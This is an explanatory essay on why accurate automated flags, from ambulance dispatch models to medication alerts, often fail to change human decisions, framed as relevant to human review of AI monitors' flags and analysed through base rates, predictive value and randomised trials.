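# Why accurate automated flags often fail to change human decisions, and what this means for AI monitoring

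## What a flag is and how its accuracy is measured

A flag, or alert, is a machine's signal to a person that a case may need action. The person decides whether to act. Hospital prescribing software flags drug doses that look dangerous, and intrusion detection systems flag activity on a computer network that may be an attack. Monitors, usually AI models themselves, now also check the actions of other AIs and flag suspicious ones for a person to review.

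A flag can therefore be correct without changing what people do. PSNet's *Alert Fatigue* (2019), a primer on a US government patient safety site, describes a teenager in hospital who received a 38-fold overdose of an antibiotic, largely because colleagues had advised the ordering physician to ignore the alerts. The primer also cites a newspaper investigation that attributed more than 200 deaths over five years to staff not responding properly to alarms from patient monitors. Such cases are noticed because patients were harmed, so they cannot show how often correct flags fail. A randomised trial in Copenhagen, *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues, 2021), provides stronger evidence. Its model detected more cardiac arrests from emergency calls than dispatchers did, but showing dispatchers the model's alerts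 did not significantly increase the share they recognised.

### From flag to outcome

For a flag to do any good, the machine has to raise it, and a person has to notice it, believe it and act on it. The action then has to help.

Researchers have described versions of this sequence for health software and computer security. In Coiera's version (*Assessing Technology Success and Failure Using Information Value Chain Theory*, 2019), a user interacts with the software, receives information and makes a different decision, which changes the process of care and then the patient's outcome. Cranor's *A Framework for Reasoning About the Human in the Loop* divides the middle of the sequence into smaller steps, asking whether users notice a security warning, understand it, think it is accurate and are able to act on it. Cranor treats these steps as a checklist because people can skip or repeat them.

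The sequence can fail at the start. The machine may not flag a case that has the problem, or the flag may never reach the screen because the software has broken down or an attacker has blocked it. In either case, the person is no better off than without the machine.

If the flag does appear, the person may not see it. Web browsers in the 2000s showed a small lock icon when a connection was encrypted, but Cranor cites an eye-tracking study in which most users did not look for it. The lock was a passive indicator, which is easy to overlook. An active warning is much harder to miss because it interrupts users until they respond, though they can still click through it without reading it. People who do read the warning may not understand it, or may understand that there is a danger but not know what to do about it.

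The person must then believe the warning. Someone who has seen a system raise false alarms has a reason to doubt its next alarm. Training does not reliably remove this doubt. Cranor observes that experts follow complicated instructions better than novices do but may also be more inclined to second-guess a warning, and can wrongly conclude that the risk is small.

People who believe a flag may still not act on it. Acting takes time away from their main job, and sometimes they are unable to. Cranor gives the example of a user who knows that the anti-virus software is out of date but cannot find the menu item that updates it.

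Finally, the action itself may achieve nothing. Coiera describes a case in cardiac rehabilitation where software sent clinical teams reports on the quality of their care. Of 1,000 quality indicators in the reports, 614 showed poor performance. The teams marked 379 of these for action and carried out changes on 31, but no outcomes changed. About 3% of the indicators led the teams to change anything (0.61 × 0.62 × 0.08), and by far the steepest loss came after they had decided to act. Coiera concludes that a better tool would not have changed the result, whereas more staff time and stronger leadership might have. The percentages do not carry over to alerts in general, because these were periodic reports rather than warnings about individual patients. But the same method can be applied to alerts, by counting the cases left after each step to find where most are lost.

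Coiera also borrows the principle from decision theory that new information has no value if it changes neither a decision nor an outcome. By that standard, a correct flag has no value if the person had already spotted the problem, even though they didn't ignore the flag.

### What "accurate" can mean

The base rate is the share of all cases that truly have the problem being looked for. Sensitivity is the share of those true cases that the machine flags, and specificity is the share of harmless cases that it leaves unflagged. Sensitivity and specificity both describe how the machine treats cases whose true nature is already known. The person looking at a flag is in the opposite position, knowing that the machine has flagged the case and wanting to know whether the problem is real. The number that answers this is the positive predictive value, the share of flags that are true. Altman and Bland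 (1994), in *Diagnostic tests 2*, give the formula, here with "base rate" in place of their "prevalence":

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × base rate) / [(sensitivity × base rate) + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)]

The numerator is the share of all cases that are both true and flagged. The denominator adds the share that are harmless but flagged, so it equals the share of all cases that are flagged.

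To illustrate the formula, suppose a machine checks 10,000 cases, of which 100 are true, so the base rate is 1%. Its sensitivity is 90% and its specificity is 95%.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| True cases | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless cases | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 585 | 9,415 | 10,000 |

The machine flags 90% of the true cases, but only 90 of its 585 flags are true, a positive predictive value of 15.4%. The other 495 flags are false because the harmless group is so large that 5% of it outnumbers 90% of the true cases. The machine classifies about 95% of all cases correctly, but that figure is close to useless here because a machine that never raised a flag would score 99%.

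The same machine's flags can therefore be mostly right in one setting and mostly wrong in another. Altman and Bland give the example of a liver scan with a sensitivity of about 90% and a specificity of 63%. In a group of patients where three-quarters had a liver abnormality, 88% of positive scans were correct. If only a quarter had one, the same scan's positive results would be correct 45% of the time. A developer's report of high sensitivity is therefore not enough to predict what share of flags will be correct once the machine is in use.

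People find it hard to estimate how likely a positive result is to be correct, even when their work depends on it. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (von Felten, Schöning et al., 2025) uses the standard example of breast cancer screening. With a sensitivity of 80%, a specificity of 90% and a base rate of 1%, only about 7% of women who test positive once have cancer. Physicians given this problem often answer 80%, the sensitivity, which is more than ten times too high.

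In computer security the base rates can be far lower. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, imagined a small network that produces a million log records a day, about 20 of which come from real intrusions. If a detector caught every intrusion and raised a false alarm on one harmless record in 100,000, two-thirds of its alarms would be true. If it raised a false alarm on one in 1,000 (a specificity of 99.9%), about 2% would be true. Axelsson assumed these quantities rather than measuring them, but the conclusion does not depend on their exact values. When the problem is rare enough, the share of flags that are true depends mostly on the false alarm rate, and improving sensitivity hardly changes it.

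### Overrides, compliance and correctable misses

An override is a decision to dismiss a flag or act against it. Medical researchers often count overrides but much less often assess whether they were appropriate. *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support* (Ray, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) examined 22 systematic reviews of alerts to physicians and other prescribers. Ten of the reviews reported an override rate, and three reported how many overrides were appropriate.

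The omission is serious because an override can be correct. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses With a Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support* (Park, Chae and colleagues, 2022) reviews the patient records behind 382 medication alerts in the emergency department of a Seoul hospital. A physician, a pharmacist and a nurse judged that only 28 of the alerts (7.3%) were relevant to the patient. Doctors had overridden 355 of the 382 (92.9%), but the reviewers considered 92.4% of the doctors' responses appropriate. The doctors wrongly overrode 15 relevant alerts, which is about 4% of all the alerts but more than half of the relevant ones.

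Park and colleagues drew their sample from the 20 medication alerts that doctors overrode frequently, so the override rate is not typical of the whole system. The reviewers agreed only moderately about the alerts and less well about the responses. The count also depended on how the researchers defined an override. The software logged 182 of the 382 alerts as heeded, but the researchers counted an alert as overridden if the doctor issued the identical prescription to the same patient within 48 hours. By that rule, at least 155 of the 182 were overrides.

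Compliance means acting as a flag advises, whether or not the flag is right. It is no better than the override rate as a measure of success. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) points out that users of a very accurate system can do well by accepting everything it suggests, even if they cannot tell its good advice from its bad. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) therefore counts four outcomes separately: following correct advice, following wrong advice, overriding correct advice and overriding wrong advice. The accuracy of the final decisions does not show which of these has changed.

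Their experiment shows why the separation is useful. They asked 240 people to judge used-car prices with help from an AI system that combined an assessment of the photographs with an assessment of the specifications. Some participants saw both assessments as well as the combined advice. These participants followed the advice more often when the two assessments agreed, even though the researchers had chosen the cars so that the advice was right 75% of the time whether or not they agreed.

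What matters for the value of a flag is compliance on one particular group of cases. A correctable miss is a true case that the machine flags and the person would have missed alone. Only there can a correct flag turn a wrong decision into a right one, which gives a simple formula:

extra correct decisions = correctable misses × compliance on those cases

In the invented example, 90 of the machine's 585 flags were true. If people working alone would have caught 80 of those 90 cases, the flags can improve at most ten decisions, the ones people would have missed. Five decisions improve if people comply with half of those ten flags.

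If the same people correctly dismissed all 495 false flags and wrongly dismissed five true ones, an override log would show 500 overrides out of 585 flags, a rate of 85%, even though 99% of those overrides would be right. Urging the staff to comply more could recover the five missed cases, but it could also lead them to act on some of the 495 harmless ones. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how harmful a miss is compared with a needless action.

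When accurate flags improve few decisions, people may have disregarded flags they needed, or they may have needed hardly any. The formula also separates these two cases, and only the first is a failure to heed a correct flag. For example, if people could have caught 89 of the 90 flagged cases without the machine, it could have improved at most one decision, even though its sensitivity, specificity and positive predictive value would have been exactly the same.

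Once a flag is on the screen, nobody can observe what the person would have done without it, so a study has to be designed to find out. One solution is to record the person's judgement before showing the machine's advice. Von Felten and colleagues did this with an online tool for telling colds, influenza and dengue fever apart, then looked at the cases where the participant began with a wrong answer and the advice was right. They left out every case in which the two already agreed, because they hold that such cases cannot show whether a person relied on the machine. However, committing to an answer beforehand may change how people treat the advice, and most alerts don't work this way. Another solution is to show flags for a random half of cases and hide them for the rest. The hidden half gives the rate at which people miss flagged cases unaided, but not which individual cases in the other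 half they would have missed.

There are four main explanations of why people override correct flags. One is that they sensibly discount flags because most of those they receive are false. Another is that volume and repetition wear down their attention until they stop responding even to alerts that matter. Many correct flags may also be useless to the people who receive them, because the flags repeat what they already know or give them no way to check or act on them. Or people may trust their own judgement too much, and so give too little weight to a machine that is right when they are wrong.

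## What happened when ambulance dispatchers were given machine advice

Ambulance dispatch is a useful place to start testing these explanations because researchers have run randomised trials of machine advice there. In Copenhagen, the advice made no clear difference to what dispatchers did. In central Sweden, dispatchers given a different kind of advice usually followed it, and their decisions improved a little.

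### The Copenhagen cardiac arrest trial

When someone's heart stops, the chance of survival falls by roughly 10% for every minute without chest compressions. A dispatcher can tell the caller how to give them, but first has to identify the cardiac arrest from the caller's description. Dispatchers get little practice at this. *On Assessing Trustworthy AI in Healthcare* (Zicari, Brusseau and colleagues, 2021), an assessment of the Copenhagen system written with two of the researchers who ran the trial, reports that cardiac arrests make up about 1% of emergency calls and that each of the city's roughly 65 dispatchers handles 10 to 20 of them a year.

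A Danish company, Corti, built a model that turns the speech in a call into text and estimates, second by second, how likely it is that the patient is in cardiac arrest. *Machine learning as a supportive tool to recognize cardiac arrest* (Blomberg, Folke and colleagues, 2019) tested the model on recordings of 108,607 calls from 2014, of which 918 concerned cardiac arrests. The model flagged 772 of the 918 (84.1%), whereas the dispatchers had recognised 665 (72.4%). The model was also faster, with a median time of 44 seconds compared with 54 for the dispatchers.

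The randomised trial ran the same model on live calls from September 2018 to December 2019. Whenever the model flagged a possible cardiac arrest, the system randomly either showed the dispatcher an alert or withheld it. The alert was a conspicuous message on the dispatcher's main screen that did not interrupt anything else, and dispatchers could ignore it. They had helped design it in workshops. The lead researcher presented the system at four one-hour staff meetings, and every alert was shown for a month before the trial so that most dispatchers would have seen one.

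The model flagged 5,847 calls, of which 5,242 entered the trial. Of these, 4,283 were false alerts and could not count towards the main result. The researchers also excluded 305 other calls, for example where a bystander had started compressions before phoning. That left 654 confirmed arrests.

| | Alert hidden (336 arrests) | Alert shown (318 arrests) |
|---|---|---|
| Dispatcher recognised the arrest | 304 (90.5%) | 296 (93.1%) |
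| Average time from alert to recognition | 22 seconds | 20 seconds |
| Dispatcher began compression instructions | 208 (61.9%) | 206 (64.8%) |

If the alerts had no effect, chance would still produce a gap in recognition at least this large about 15% of the time (P = .15). The differences in compression instructions and in the time dispatchers took to recognise an arrest could also easily have arisen by chance.

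Over all 169,049 calls the model processed, its sensitivity was 85.0%, compared with 77.5% for the dispatchers. But the model's positive predictive value was only 17.8%, while that of the dispatchers' suspicions was 55.8%.

### Did the dispatchers fail to comply?

Blomberg and colleagues concluded that dispatchers appeared not to have complied with the alerts, and wrote that they should have trained the dispatchers more. Amann, Vetter and colleagues (2022) went further in *To explain or not to explain?*, another analysis of the same system, writing that dispatchers rarely acted adequately on the alerts.

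The recognition figures are weak evidence for either statement. Dispatchers recognised 90.5% of the flagged arrests even when the alerts were hidden, so showing the alerts could have added at most 9.5 percentage points, and only if every dispatcher had obeyed every alert. The researchers had chosen the size of the trial to detect a gain of 10 points, which was more than the alerts could have produced.

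The 10-point figure came from the 2019 test, where it was roughly the gap in sensitivity between the model and the dispatchers across all arrests. But an alert can only help with arrests that the model flags, and dispatchers do better on those than on the rest. In the 2019 data, they had already recognised 655 of the 772 arrests that the model caught, or 85%. The calls that were easy for the model were mostly easy for people too, and dispatchers recognised only 10 arrests that the model missed. Even on those figures, a 10-point gain would have required dispatchers to act on the alert in about two-thirds of the flagged arrests they would otherwise have missed.

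By the time of the trial, the figure had risen from 85% to 90.5%, which left even less room for improvement. The project itself may have caused part of this rise. The same dispatchers handled calls with and without alerts, and months of training and alerts could have made them listen harder for cardiac arrest in every call. The ambulance service foresaw this, and one aim listed in the trial's registry entry, *machine learning assisted recognition of out of hospital cardiac arrest*, was to find out whether any improvement came from the alerts or from dispatchers' increased focus on the condition. Because the trial hid half the alerts, it could measure the effect of seeing an alert, but not an improvement that reached both groups.

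The trial does allow a rough estimate of how often dispatchers complied with alerts on arrests they would otherwise have missed. If dispatchers who saw alerts would otherwise have missed 9.5% of arrests, like their colleagues in the other group, they would have missed about 30 of the 318. They missed 22, which suggests that the alerts prevented about 8 of 30 misses, a compliance rate of roughly a quarter. This estimate is very uncertain, though. A standard 95% confidence interval for the difference in recognition runs from about −2 to +7 points, so the alerts could plausibly have prevented none of the misses or around 70% of them. To have a good (80%) chance of detecting a true gain of 2.6 points, the researchers would have needed about 1,700 arrests in each group, which would have taken about seven years to collect at the trial's rate.

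The timing is better evidence that dispatchers didn't simply accept the alerts. In most calls the alert could have saved time, because it came on average 20 seconds before the dispatcher recognised the arrest. But dispatchers who saw the alert took almost exactly as long to recognise an arrest as those whose alert was hidden.

Whether that counts as non-compliance depends on what the dispatchers were supposed to do. According to the trial report, a dispatcher who heeded an alert was to send an ambulance and a doctor's vehicle at once. Zicari et al. and Amann et al. instead describe an instruction to ask the caller again whether the patient was conscious and breathing. Amann et al. add that the dispatcher was then free to disregard the alert. Under this version, a dispatcher who asked again, was told that the patient was breathing and disregarded the alert had followed the protocol. Asking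 again would also have used up some of the 20 seconds.

Asking again may not help much, because people in cardiac arrest often gasp and bystanders can mistake this for normal breathing. The 2019 paper cites research that found such gasping in 55% of witnessed arrests, and in its own data dispatchers were less likely to recognise witnessed arrests than unwitnessed ones. So a dispatcher could check an alert and still get the wrong answer. None of the published accounts reports how often dispatchers repeated the questions, a figure that would help to separate those who checked an alert from those who ignored it.

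The trial's 4,283 false alerts were also shown to dispatchers or hidden from them at random, so comparing the two groups could have settled whether the alerts influenced dispatchers at all. If dispatchers sent more ambulances and doctors when they saw a false alert than when it was hidden, the alerts were changing decisions. With so many cases, even a modest effect would be visible. But Blomberg and colleagues report the responses to false alerts only for both groups combined.

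Dispatchers more often recognised an arrest without starting compression instructions than failed to recognise it. In the group with hidden alerts, they missed 32 arrests and recognised another 96 without starting instructions. In the group where alerts appeared, the figures were 22 and 90. Only a small part of the failure to start instructions was because callers were entirely unable to reach the patient. As in Coiera's cardiac rehabilitation example, most of the failures came after the point where better information could have helped.

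### What the unheeded flags were worth

Blomberg and colleagues calculated that dispatchers would have recognised 54 more cardiac arrests if they had obeyed every alert, including the hidden ones. In 32 of those cases, the alert was hidden from dispatchers. In the other 22, over 16 months, dispatchers saw a correct alert and still failed to recognise the arrest.

Full compliance would also have had a cost. Of the 4,283 false alerts, 2,764 had received the full response of an ambulance and a doctor anyway, presumably because many of those callers were describing some other serious emergency. The other 1,519 had not, so obeying every alert would have meant sending 1,519 more full responses, or about 28 for each additional arrest recognised. Among the flags that dispatchers had not already acted on, the share that were true was therefore

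54 / (54 + 1,519) = 3.4%

This is far below the 17.8% for all the model's flags. Dispatchers had already identified most of the correctly flagged calls by listening to the caller, and nearly all the remaining flags were false. The positive predictive value across all flags can therefore greatly overstate how often a person would be right to change their mind because of one.

The 3.4% is approximate because the 54 arrests come only from the 654 that the researchers analysed. If the 305 other excluded calls were all real arrests and dispatchers missed them at the same rate, the share would be about 5%. The calculation also combines two slightly different measures, arrests that dispatchers did not recognise (the 54) and calls to which they did not send a full response (the 1,519).

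A flag with a 3.4% chance of being true may still be worth acting on. Sending the additional 1,519 responses would have increased ambulance dispatches by only 2.7%, and a missed cardiac arrest is usually fatal. But most recognised arrests are fatal too. Survival is generally below 10%, so recognising 54 more arrests would probably have meant a handful of additional survivors at most, and the doctors' vehicles might have been needed elsewhere. The trial did not measure survival. The researchers told Zicari and colleagues that doing so would have required running the trial for about eight years or in several cities.

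Dispatchers had little chance to learn that the alerts could be useful. If the 2,581 alerts shown were spread evenly over 65 dispatchers and 16 months, each dispatcher would have seen two or three a month. Roughly 30 of those alerts flagged a miss that the dispatcher could have corrected, which is about one per dispatcher every three years. Ambulance crews had no structured way of reporting back, so a dispatcher who dismissed one of these alerts might not have found out that it was right.

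Zicari and colleagues suggest three hypotheses for the trial's result that still need testing: distrust, inattention and alert fatigue. There were only two or three alerts a month, which is evidence against fatigue caused by the number of alerts alone. The ambulance service began using the system routinely in autumn 2020, before the results were published.

### The Swedish trial

Spangler, Morelli and colleagues (2026), in *Machine learning assisted differentiation of low acuity patients at dispatch*, report MADLAD, a trial they ran at two Swedish dispatch centres from February 2021 to December 2024. It dealt with a different decision, which was how to choose who gets an ambulance when two or more patients with low-priority conditions are waiting and only one ambulance is free. Nurses at these centres answer the calls and decide how urgent each one is, but a separate ambulance dispatcher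 assigns the vehicles and so has to make this choice.

In the trial, the dispatcher ticked the waiting patients on the screen and pressed a button to compare them. In a random half of these comparisons, the software marked the patient with the highest risk score, which a model had calculated from the nurses' notes and the answers to their questions. In the other half, it calculated the scores but did not show them. Either way, the dispatcher then spoke to the nurses and sent the ambulance to whichever patient they thought needed it most.

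Spangler and colleagues counted a decision as correct if the first ambulance went to the patient who turned out to be sickest, judged by a standard score based on pulse, breathing and other vital signs. The ambulance crew usually measured these on arrival. If patients tied for the highest score, choosing any of them counted as correct. By this measure, choosing at random would have been correct 55.7% of the time.

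In the 1,245 situations the researchers analysed, dispatchers chose correctly 62.5% of the time without the advice and 68.3% with it. The odds ratio was 1.28 (95% confidence interval 1.00 to 1.63, p = 0.047), which only just passes the usual threshold for significance. The researchers filled in missing vital signs using a statistical procedure that involves random draws, and they report that changing the random seed, the number that starts the procedure, can make the result non-significant.

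The effect on dispatchers' behaviour was much clearer. They chose the patient with the highest risk score in 54.0% of situations when the scores were hidden and in 80.9% when the software marked that patient. The advice changed the choice in about 27 of every 100 situations. It produced only about six more correct decisions per 100, because the model was often wrong and some changes made no difference when patients tied.

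Dispatchers overrode the model's advice in 19.1% of situations. If they had always followed it, the share of correct decisions would have risen by 3.9 percentage points, to 72.2%. This implies that when dispatchers overrode the advice, the model's choice was correct about 20 percentage points more often than theirs.

The software also marked the patient in red when the model's confidence was high and orange when it was low. Amann and colleagues had suggested the lack of such a feature as one reason for distrust in Copenhagen. The model's choice was correct in 78.5% of the high-confidence situations and 67.4% of the low-confidence ones, but dispatchers followed it almost equally often in both (81.7% and 80.3%).

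They lost the most accuracy by overriding the red advice. If they had always followed it and kept their own decisions in the orange cases, they would have been right 71.8% of the time, nearly as often as if they had followed all the advice. Spangler and colleagues do not explain why marking the model's confidence had so little effect on people's decisions. One possibility is that red and orange both look like warnings, and neither obviously means "the model is more likely to be right".

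Spangler and colleagues also found no clear decline in compliance over 46 months, but the data do not exclude one. They estimated that the odds of following the advice fell by 2% a month (p = 0.07), which would correspond to a fall in compliance from roughly 87% to 73% over the whole period.

The trial has other weaknesses. The researchers stopped it before reaching the planned 1,500 situations because the results had to go into a doctoral thesis. The group with advice had more situations (660) than the group without (585), and Spangler and colleagues suspect that some dispatchers pressed the button again when no advice appeared. The software was written to catch such attempts, and the researchers excluded those they identified. If the suspicion is right, the groups are harder to compare, but it also means that some dispatchers wanted the advice enough to try to get around the trial.

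### Why the two trials may have come out differently

The trials differed in nearly every respect that could affect whether people follow advice.

| | Copenhagen | Sweden |
|---|---|---|
| What prompted the advice | The model suspected an arrest during a call | The dispatcher pressed a button |
| Decision | Is this a cardiac arrest? | Which patient gets the free ambulance? |
| Share of advice that was correct | 17.8% | 72.2% |
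| Cost of following wrong advice | An unnecessary ambulance and doctor | A longer wait for a sicker patient |
| Correct decisions without advice | 90.5% of flagged arrests | 62.5% |
| Correct decisions with advice | 93.1% of flagged arrests | 68.3% |
| Largest possible gain | 9.5 points | 9.7 points |

The last row of the table rules out the explanation that the advice had far more room to help the Swedish dispatchers. They were right much less often on their own, but the Swedish model was also much less accurate than the 90.5% the table gives for people in Copenhagen, and full compliance would have gained almost the same amount in both places. The Swedish dispatchers achieved about 60% of the possible gain and the Copenhagen dispatchers about 27%.

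The simplest explanation is that the Swedish advice was right more often and took fewer extra resources to follow. An ambulance would go to one of the waiting patients either way, so the dispatcher only had to choose which one. In Copenhagen, acting on an alert could mean sending an ambulance and a doctor who would otherwise have stayed available, and more than four in five alerts were false. Dispatchers who considered only the resources needed and the chance that the advice was right would have followed the Swedish advice more readily, however it was presented.

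The two groups of dispatchers also differed in what they knew without the machine. In Copenhagen, the dispatcher who saw the alert was talking to the caller and had usually formed a correct opinion. The Swedish dispatchers had to compare patients whom nurses had assessed. Without advice, they agreed with the model in 54.0% of situations, not much more than the 50% expected by chance between two patients, and their choices were only about seven points better than random. They may have followed the advice because they had little other information.

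Dispatchers in the Swedish trial also had to press a button to get advice, so those who received it were paying attention, had an ambulance ready to send and wanted an answer. The Copenhagen alert appeared unrequested, while the dispatcher was questioning a frightened caller. The Swedish dispatchers chose which situations to enter, and they may have left out those where they thought the answer was obvious. If so, the 80.9% compliance rate comes from dispatchers who were already unsure, and they might follow the same software's advice less often if it appeared without their asking.

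Spangler and colleagues conclude from both trials that researchers need to learn how to build trust in such tools. Trust may be part of the explanation, but neither trial measured it, and all these other differences would lead us to expect the same pattern even if dispatchers in both countries trusted their software equally.

The two trials' true effects could easily be the same. Only one trial reached statistical significance, but the intervals for the improvement overlap, running from about −2 to +7 points in Copenhagen and from 0 to about 11 in Sweden. The effects on behaviour do seem to differ. The Swedish advice clearly changed many decisions, whereas the Copenhagen alerts did not even make dispatchers noticeably faster. To find out why, researchers would have to vary one feature at a time, for example by using the same model for the same decision and randomly choosing whether its advice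 appears automatically or only on request.

### Other dispatch research in 2025 and 2026

No other randomised trial appears to have tested this. Lee, Kim and Chang (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Medical Call-Taking and Dispatch Operations*, searched six databases for studies published between January 2021 and August 2026. They found 18, and only the two trials described above were randomised. They had some concerns about bias in the Copenhagen trial and judged the Swedish trial to be at high risk of bias. Their search left out preprints and conference papers, so it could have missed a very recent trial.

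Most of the other studies measured how well a model performs on past calls. *Stroke detection in medical emergency calls* (Iversen, Ihle-Hansen and colleagues, 2026), from Bergen in Norway, is a typical recent example. It tested a model that combines a transcript of the call with the patient's medical history. The model had a sensitivity of 81.0% and a specificity of 79.6%. It also detected nine of 14 strokes that the emergency operators had missed, which gives a direct but very small count of cases in which a flag could have helped.

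However, nearly a quarter of the calls in the Norwegian data were strokes, far more than an emergency line normally receives. If strokes made up 1% of calls, only about 4% of the calls the model flagged would be strokes, at the same sensitivity and specificity. The researchers had not yet adjusted the model's threshold for live use, and no operator has received its advice during a call.

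## The view that people sensibly discount flags that are mostly false

If only 4% of a model's stroke flags were real strokes, as could happen with the Norwegian model on an ordinary emergency line, an operator who dismissed every flag would be right 96% of the time. According to the first of the four explanations, people who override such flags are often deciding well. They have learned that most of the flags are false, and they could catch the occasional correct one only by chasing all the others too.

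Whether to act on a flag depends on how bad each kind of mistake is, as well as on the chance that the flag is true. Dismissing every flag would be correct 96% of the time, but that isn't enough to justify it, because the other 4% of the time it would mean missing a stroke.

### When a flag is worth acting on

Let p be the chance that a flag is true, C_false the cost of a needless response and C_miss the cost of failing to respond to a true case. Someone who acts on the flag pays C_false if it is false, so acting costs (1 − p) × C_false on average. Someone who ignores it pays C_miss if it is true, an average of p × C_miss. Acting is therefore the better choice when

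(1 − p) × C_false < p × C_miss

which rearranges to

p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

If missing a real problem and responding needlessly are equally bad, a person should act on flags that are more than 50% likely to be true. If a miss is nine times as bad as a needless response, the threshold falls to 10%. The harm of a miss includes only what a response would have prevented. For a cardiac arrest, that is the lost chance of survival, not the value of a whole life.

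Equivalently, acting on a flag is justified if a miss is worse than (1 − p) / p needless responses, which is the number of false flags for each true one. In Copenhagen, 17.8% of alerts were true, so a dispatcher with nothing else to go on should have acted if missing an arrest was worse than about 4.6 needless responses. Most people would probably agree that it was. Among flags that dispatchers had not already acted on, 3.4% were true, so a miss had to be worse than about 28 needless responses, which is much easier to dispute.

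### Why the person's own look matters

The positive predictive value is the right value of p only for someone who knows nothing about a case except that the machine flagged it. Most people who receive flags know more. A dispatcher has heard the caller, and a doctor has usually examined the patient.

A person's own observations can change the odds that a flag is true. The new odds are the old odds multiplied by how many times more common the observation is among true flags than among false ones. In the invented example, 90 flags were true and 495 were false, so the odds were 1 to 5.5. If the person notices something four times as common among true flags, the odds become 4 to 5.5, a 42% chance that the flag is true. If it is four times as common among false flags, the odds become 1 to 22, a chance of about 4%. If a miss is ten times as bad as a needless response, responding is worthwhile when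 the chance is above about 9%. The person should therefore act on the first flag and dismiss the second, even though the machine issued both with the same confidence.

An ideal reviewer with useful knowledge would therefore act on some flags and override others. If the reviewer can't tell the flags apart, the rule gives the same result for all of them, so the best policy is to act on every flag or on none.

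### How people respond to unreliable alarms in the laboratory

Laboratory experiments can set the share of true alarms and the penalty for each mistake, then compare people's responses with the optimal ones. In *System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger*, Getty, Swets and colleagues (1995) interrupted participants' work on a tracking task with warnings, using bonuses and penalties to reward both accurate tracking and quick responses. Participants responded quickly when most warnings were true and slowly when few were. When the share of true warnings was in between, they tended to respond either quickly or slowly, rather than at a moderate speed. Getty and colleagues judged these strategies essentially optimal for the rewards on offer.

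Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, found a less sensible pattern in how often people responded. For about 90% of participants, the share of alarms they responded to roughly matched the share they expected to be true, which is called probability matching. The other 10% or so responded to all the alarms or to none.

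Matching the response rate to the share of true alarms works badly when the alarms all look alike. Suppose 25 of 100 alarms are true and the two mistakes are equally bad. Someone who ignores every alarm makes 75 correct decisions. Someone who responds to 25 at random will respond to about 6 true alarms and ignore about 56 false ones, making only 62 or 63 correct decisions. Now suppose a needless response does one unit of harm and a miss does ten. The best policy is now to respond to every alarm, which does 75 units of harm, while ignoring them all does 250. Matching doesn't adjust for this change, so it still leaves three-quarters of the true alarms unanswered and does about 206 units of harm.

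However, a matching response rate doesn't prove that people decided badly. Someone who could tell true alarms from false ones perfectly would also respond to 25 of the 100. To call matching a mistake, a researcher has to know that the participants had no way to tell which alarms were true.

Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, tested people with and without a way to check the alarms. Participants in a simulated chemical plant did sums to order supplies while an alarm system flagged containers as faulty. Depending on the group, 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the alarms were true. A correct decision earned two points and a wrong one lost two, so acting on an alarm would gain points on average only if it was more than 50% likely to be true. Participants first practised on 100 containers with feedback, and the researchers then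 told them exactly how reliable the system was.

In the first experiment, 56 students had no way to check an alarm. Of the 21 whose alarms were 70% or 90% true, 16 responded to at least nine in ten, in line with the rule. Of the 35 whose alarms were true half the time or less, 16 ignored at least nine in ten, 16 responded to some and ignored others, and three responded to nearly all. The average response rates in these groups looked like matching partly because they combined people who did opposite things. Students with a mixed strategy tended to respond more often than matching would predict. When 10% of alarms were true, for example, they responded to 20%.

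Manzey and colleagues then let another 80 students check each alarm. A check took about eight seconds and always gave the right answer, but students could not order supplies during a check. Hardly anyone ignored alarms any more. Even when only 10% of alarms were true, the students checked most of them and made the correct decision 98% of the time. In a third experiment, where a check took about 14 seconds, only three of 60 participants ignored more than 80% of their alarms. Workload did make a difference in a fourth experiment, which added another task.

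Some of this checking was wasteful under the experiment's scoring. When an alarm had a 10% chance of being true, ignoring it earned 1.6 points on average and checking it first earned 2, a gain of 0.4. But at the pace participants managed in the first experiment, the students could have earned about one point by ordering supplies during the eight seconds a check took.

*Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings* also found that people discounted warnings too little. Participants partly adjusted to how informative the warnings were, but they kept responding to worthless ones until the end of the experiment.

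People in the laboratory do discount unreliable alarms, but when they depart from the best policy, they often give poor alarms too much weight. This counts against the view that false alarms make people unreasonably dismissive. It only partly supports the view that people discount sensibly, since many participants used neither of the two strategies that could be best. The participants also had frequent alarms, clear feedback and small sums of money at stake. The Copenhagen dispatchers had few alerts and little feedback, so they had much less chance to learn a sensible policy from experience.

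### Why doctors override medication alerts

The largest body of evidence from real workplaces concerns alerts that appear when a doctor prescribes a drug. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (2020), a systematic review of 23 studies, found that prescribers overrode between 46.2% and 96.2% of alerts. Reviewers considered between 29.4% and 100% of the overrides appropriate overall, and the range was even wider for particular kinds of alert.

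| What the alert warns about | Overrides judged appropriate, range across studies |
|---|---|
| The patient has a recorded allergy | 83–100% |
| The patient already has an equivalent drug | 82–98% |
| The dose is outside the usual range | 44–89% |
| The drug or dose may not suit the patient's kidneys | 12–88% |
| The drug may be unsuitable for an older patient | 14–57% |
| Two drugs may interact | 0–84% |

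To judge whether an override was appropriate, a pharmacist or physician typically read the patient's record and applied criteria the researchers had based on guidelines and earlier research. For example, overriding an allergy alert could be appropriate if the patient had taken the drug before without a reaction. Agreement between reviewers was high in the studies that measured it, with a kappa of 0.79 to 0.97 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

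High agreement means that the reviewers applied the criteria in the same way, but they could still have been too lenient or too strict. "Will monitor" was one of the most common reasons prescribers gave, and reviewers could accept it without confirming that anyone had monitored the patient. But reviewers also relied on the record, and a doctor may have had a good reason that nobody wrote down.

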